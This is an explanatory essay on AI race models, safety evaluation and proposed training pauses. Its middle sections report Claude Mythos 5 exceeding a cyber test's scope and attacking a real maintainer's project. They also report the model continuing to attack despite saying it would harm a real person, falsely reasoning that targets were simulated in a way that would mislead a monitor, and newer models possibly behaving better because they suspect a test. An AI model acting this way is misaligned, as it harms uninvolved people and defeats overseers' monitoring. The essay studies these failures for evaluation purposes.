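Besides past conduct, Anthropic cites experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of them. One limitation it lists is that a model's propensities might change suddenly as models grow. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. That review would be as weak as Fuchs's promise to the Birmingham police if it were the main evidence, but as an addition it may catch errors that people missed.

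### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model how competition can reduce precautions. In their model, $n$ teams try to build the first decisive AI system. Each team has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of precaution $s$ from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

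Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Disaster follows with probability $1 - s$, where $s$ is the winner's level of precaution. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. When $e$ is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when $e$ is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and that all teams choose the same $s$. If one team trims its precautions by a small amount $\delta$, its chance of winning rises by $\delta/\mu$. Each win it takes from a rival is worth $s$ instead of $(1-e)s$, a gain of $es$. The cost is an extra chance $\delta$ of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

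$$\frac{\delta}{n} = \frac{\delta}{\mu}\, e s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{ne},$$

or when precautions are complete, if the formula gives more than 1. Extra rivals lower $s$ because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose carelessness causes the disaster, while cutting corners improves its chances as much as before.

If two companies with $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$ know nothing about capabilities, each chooses $s = 0.5$, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both know that their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the leader can take precautions only up to its lead of 0.1, because if it took more, the second company could win by taking none. The chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. If the capabilities were 0.9 and 0.3, the lead would be 0.6 and the chance only 40 per cent. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chance is 67 per cent.

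| Companies | Chance of disaster if nobody knows capabilities | Average chance if everybody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Reducing enmity helps a great deal. If $e$ falls to a half, two companies that know nothing about capabilities take complete precautions, and the danger disappears. Adding a rival can also help. If $e$ is only 0.1 and each company knows only its own capability, a third company raises the winner's average precaution slightly, from 0.61 to 0.63, because the most capable of three companies is usually stronger than the most capable of two and can take more care.

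Later researchers have questioned the result about information. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager built a similar model in which a small lead improves a team's chances without guaranteeing victory. They found that teams cut corners when they learn a rival is close, but can relax when they learn the gap is wide, as the company with a capability of 0.9 could. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, found that the need for regulation depends on how soon someone can win and how likely a careless developer is to suffer a setback.

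The original model also leaves out customers, courts and employees, who can all reward care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says other companies then become much more interested in that practice. In the model, a unit of precaution would then cost a company less than a unit of speed. If it costs only half as much, the two companies in the example again take complete precautions.

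Amodei is hardly neutral about how well his own strategy works, and he accepts that competition also pushes standards down. He writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the model, the dangerous case is a narrow lead that everyone can see, and published test scores make leads fairly easy to see.

### What Claude Mythos 5 answered and what it did

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The test ran with internet access, which was standard for these tests at the time, and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case it attacked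 a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) found that the attack caused no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI replayed the episode in simulation. AISI stopped the model just before the attack and added facts to the model's summary of its work so far. Each fact suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. AISI then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

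After the investigators added about four facts, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with 16 added facts. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Most of the other models the investigators tested showed a similar gap, though the result depended partly on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models, all from Anthropic.

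An official who approved Mythos 5 because it gave the right answers would have repeated the mistake MI5 made with Fuchs when it checked whether he was politically active instead of checking whom he met. The answers showed that the model could recognise harm, but the official needed to know whether it would act on that recognition during a long and difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over less well to such tasks than to direct questions. The test ran without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't show how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use.

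Watching how a model behaves is better than asking about its behaviour, but the model may recognise the test. Newer Claude models attacked less often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AISI's investigators think Claude Opus 5.5 did better partly because it reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

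The model's written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. During its attacks, Mythos 5 often claimed, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated, and a monitor that accepted this reasoning would find nothing wrong. The investigators therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. Good behaviour should count for much less if the model suspects a test. Similarly, months of surveillance in 1947 revealed little about Fuchs while he was avoiding his Soviet contacts.

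### Who has seen the evidence

A government or customer that relies on someone else's evaluation of a model is in much the same position as Groves was with the British Mission. In September 2026 the two countries' roles were reversed. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 after giving it only to American vetting organisations, the first time it had bypassed the British institute. Anthropic at first offered the model only to American organisations, so a British test may have seemed less urgent. But at release, British officials who wanted to know its risks had to depend on American conclusions. AISI later included Mythos 5.1 in its replay and found that the model, too, often attacked in situations where it answered that attacking would harm real people.

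People also drop the caveats from a verdict as they pass it on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that METR questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk is low. A customer may hear only that the risk is low.

Outside evaluators often depend on the developer for their evidence. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests, and found three incidents. Only while gathering material for METR did the company notice that the search had missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the omission. But METR could not have noticed it independently, because it did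 not know the transcripts existed, and a less careful developer might not have searched again.

AISI was better placed in July because it had run the test itself. It then worked closely with Anthropic, and they agreed to let a few researchers on each side read the unredacted transcripts. AISI is also sharing them with METR for a separate review. The three organisations can correct one another's interpretations, and the disagreement about the newer models suggests that AISI and Anthropic did not simply copy each other. But none of them can learn from these transcripts what the model would do in a different kind of test.

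As with clearances, a second evaluation adds little if it mostly copies the first. Suppose a developer's evaluation misses 40 per cent of dangerous models. If a second evaluation is equally good and independent, 16 per cent of dangerous models will pass both. If the second evaluator reuses the developer's tests, and so copies its result three times in four and reaches an independent one otherwise, 34 per cent will pass both.

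Rivals may also depend on one another's evaluations. Anthropic promises to follow its stricter industry-wide recommendations in some situations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Another company's safety case could then affect how strong Anthropic's own protections are, although Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. For its own reports, Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to request an external review and to approve the company's choice of reviewer. This makes it harder for the company to choose a friendly reviewer, but the reviewer still needs to be able to run new tests.

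### Buying time

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The full passage appears in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He said the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

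Amodei also writes in his essay that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. For the whole industry, he proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that these measures would delay the most powerful systems only a little. The first three estimates in the table come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The last comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), which proposes capping the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable.

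| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; about 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months; about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15 per cent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year before AI research accelerates out of control |

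The waits gain so little time because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. But they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results do not independently confirm the project's. Lifland thinks that model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

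A waiting period gives evaluators time to examine a model before it influences its successor. AISI published its first account of the July incident within about a week of identifying it, so 14 days may be enough to notice a serious problem. Explaining the incident took much longer, and AISI and Anthropic published their alignment investigations on 23 October. That was 87 days after the date in AISI's incident number, which is close to the top of Amodei's proposed range.

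Some critics want far more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the AI race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and says the driver should stop, not slow down a little. Lifland wants an early pause in AI research while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

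A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used a numerical example to argue against stopping alone. If a company thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that things will go well if it develops the technology quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if someone else does, then stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. The arithmetic is right, but every company in the race can believe that it is the safest, and they cannot all be right.

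Another commenter asked whether outsiders could tell a real training delay from an ordinary gap between projects. At present they mostly have to take Anthropic's word for it. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. The auditor could then see whether a company had slowed its research or only moved it to another project.

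David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it seeks rules to protect itself from competitors. The suspicion has some basis. Mowshowitz describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled it better. Compulsory audits would also cost small developers a larger share of their budgets, which is why Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller companies unnecessary burdens. The accusation is weaker against the waiting period, because a wait would hold back whichever company had the strongest new model and give its rivals time to catch up.
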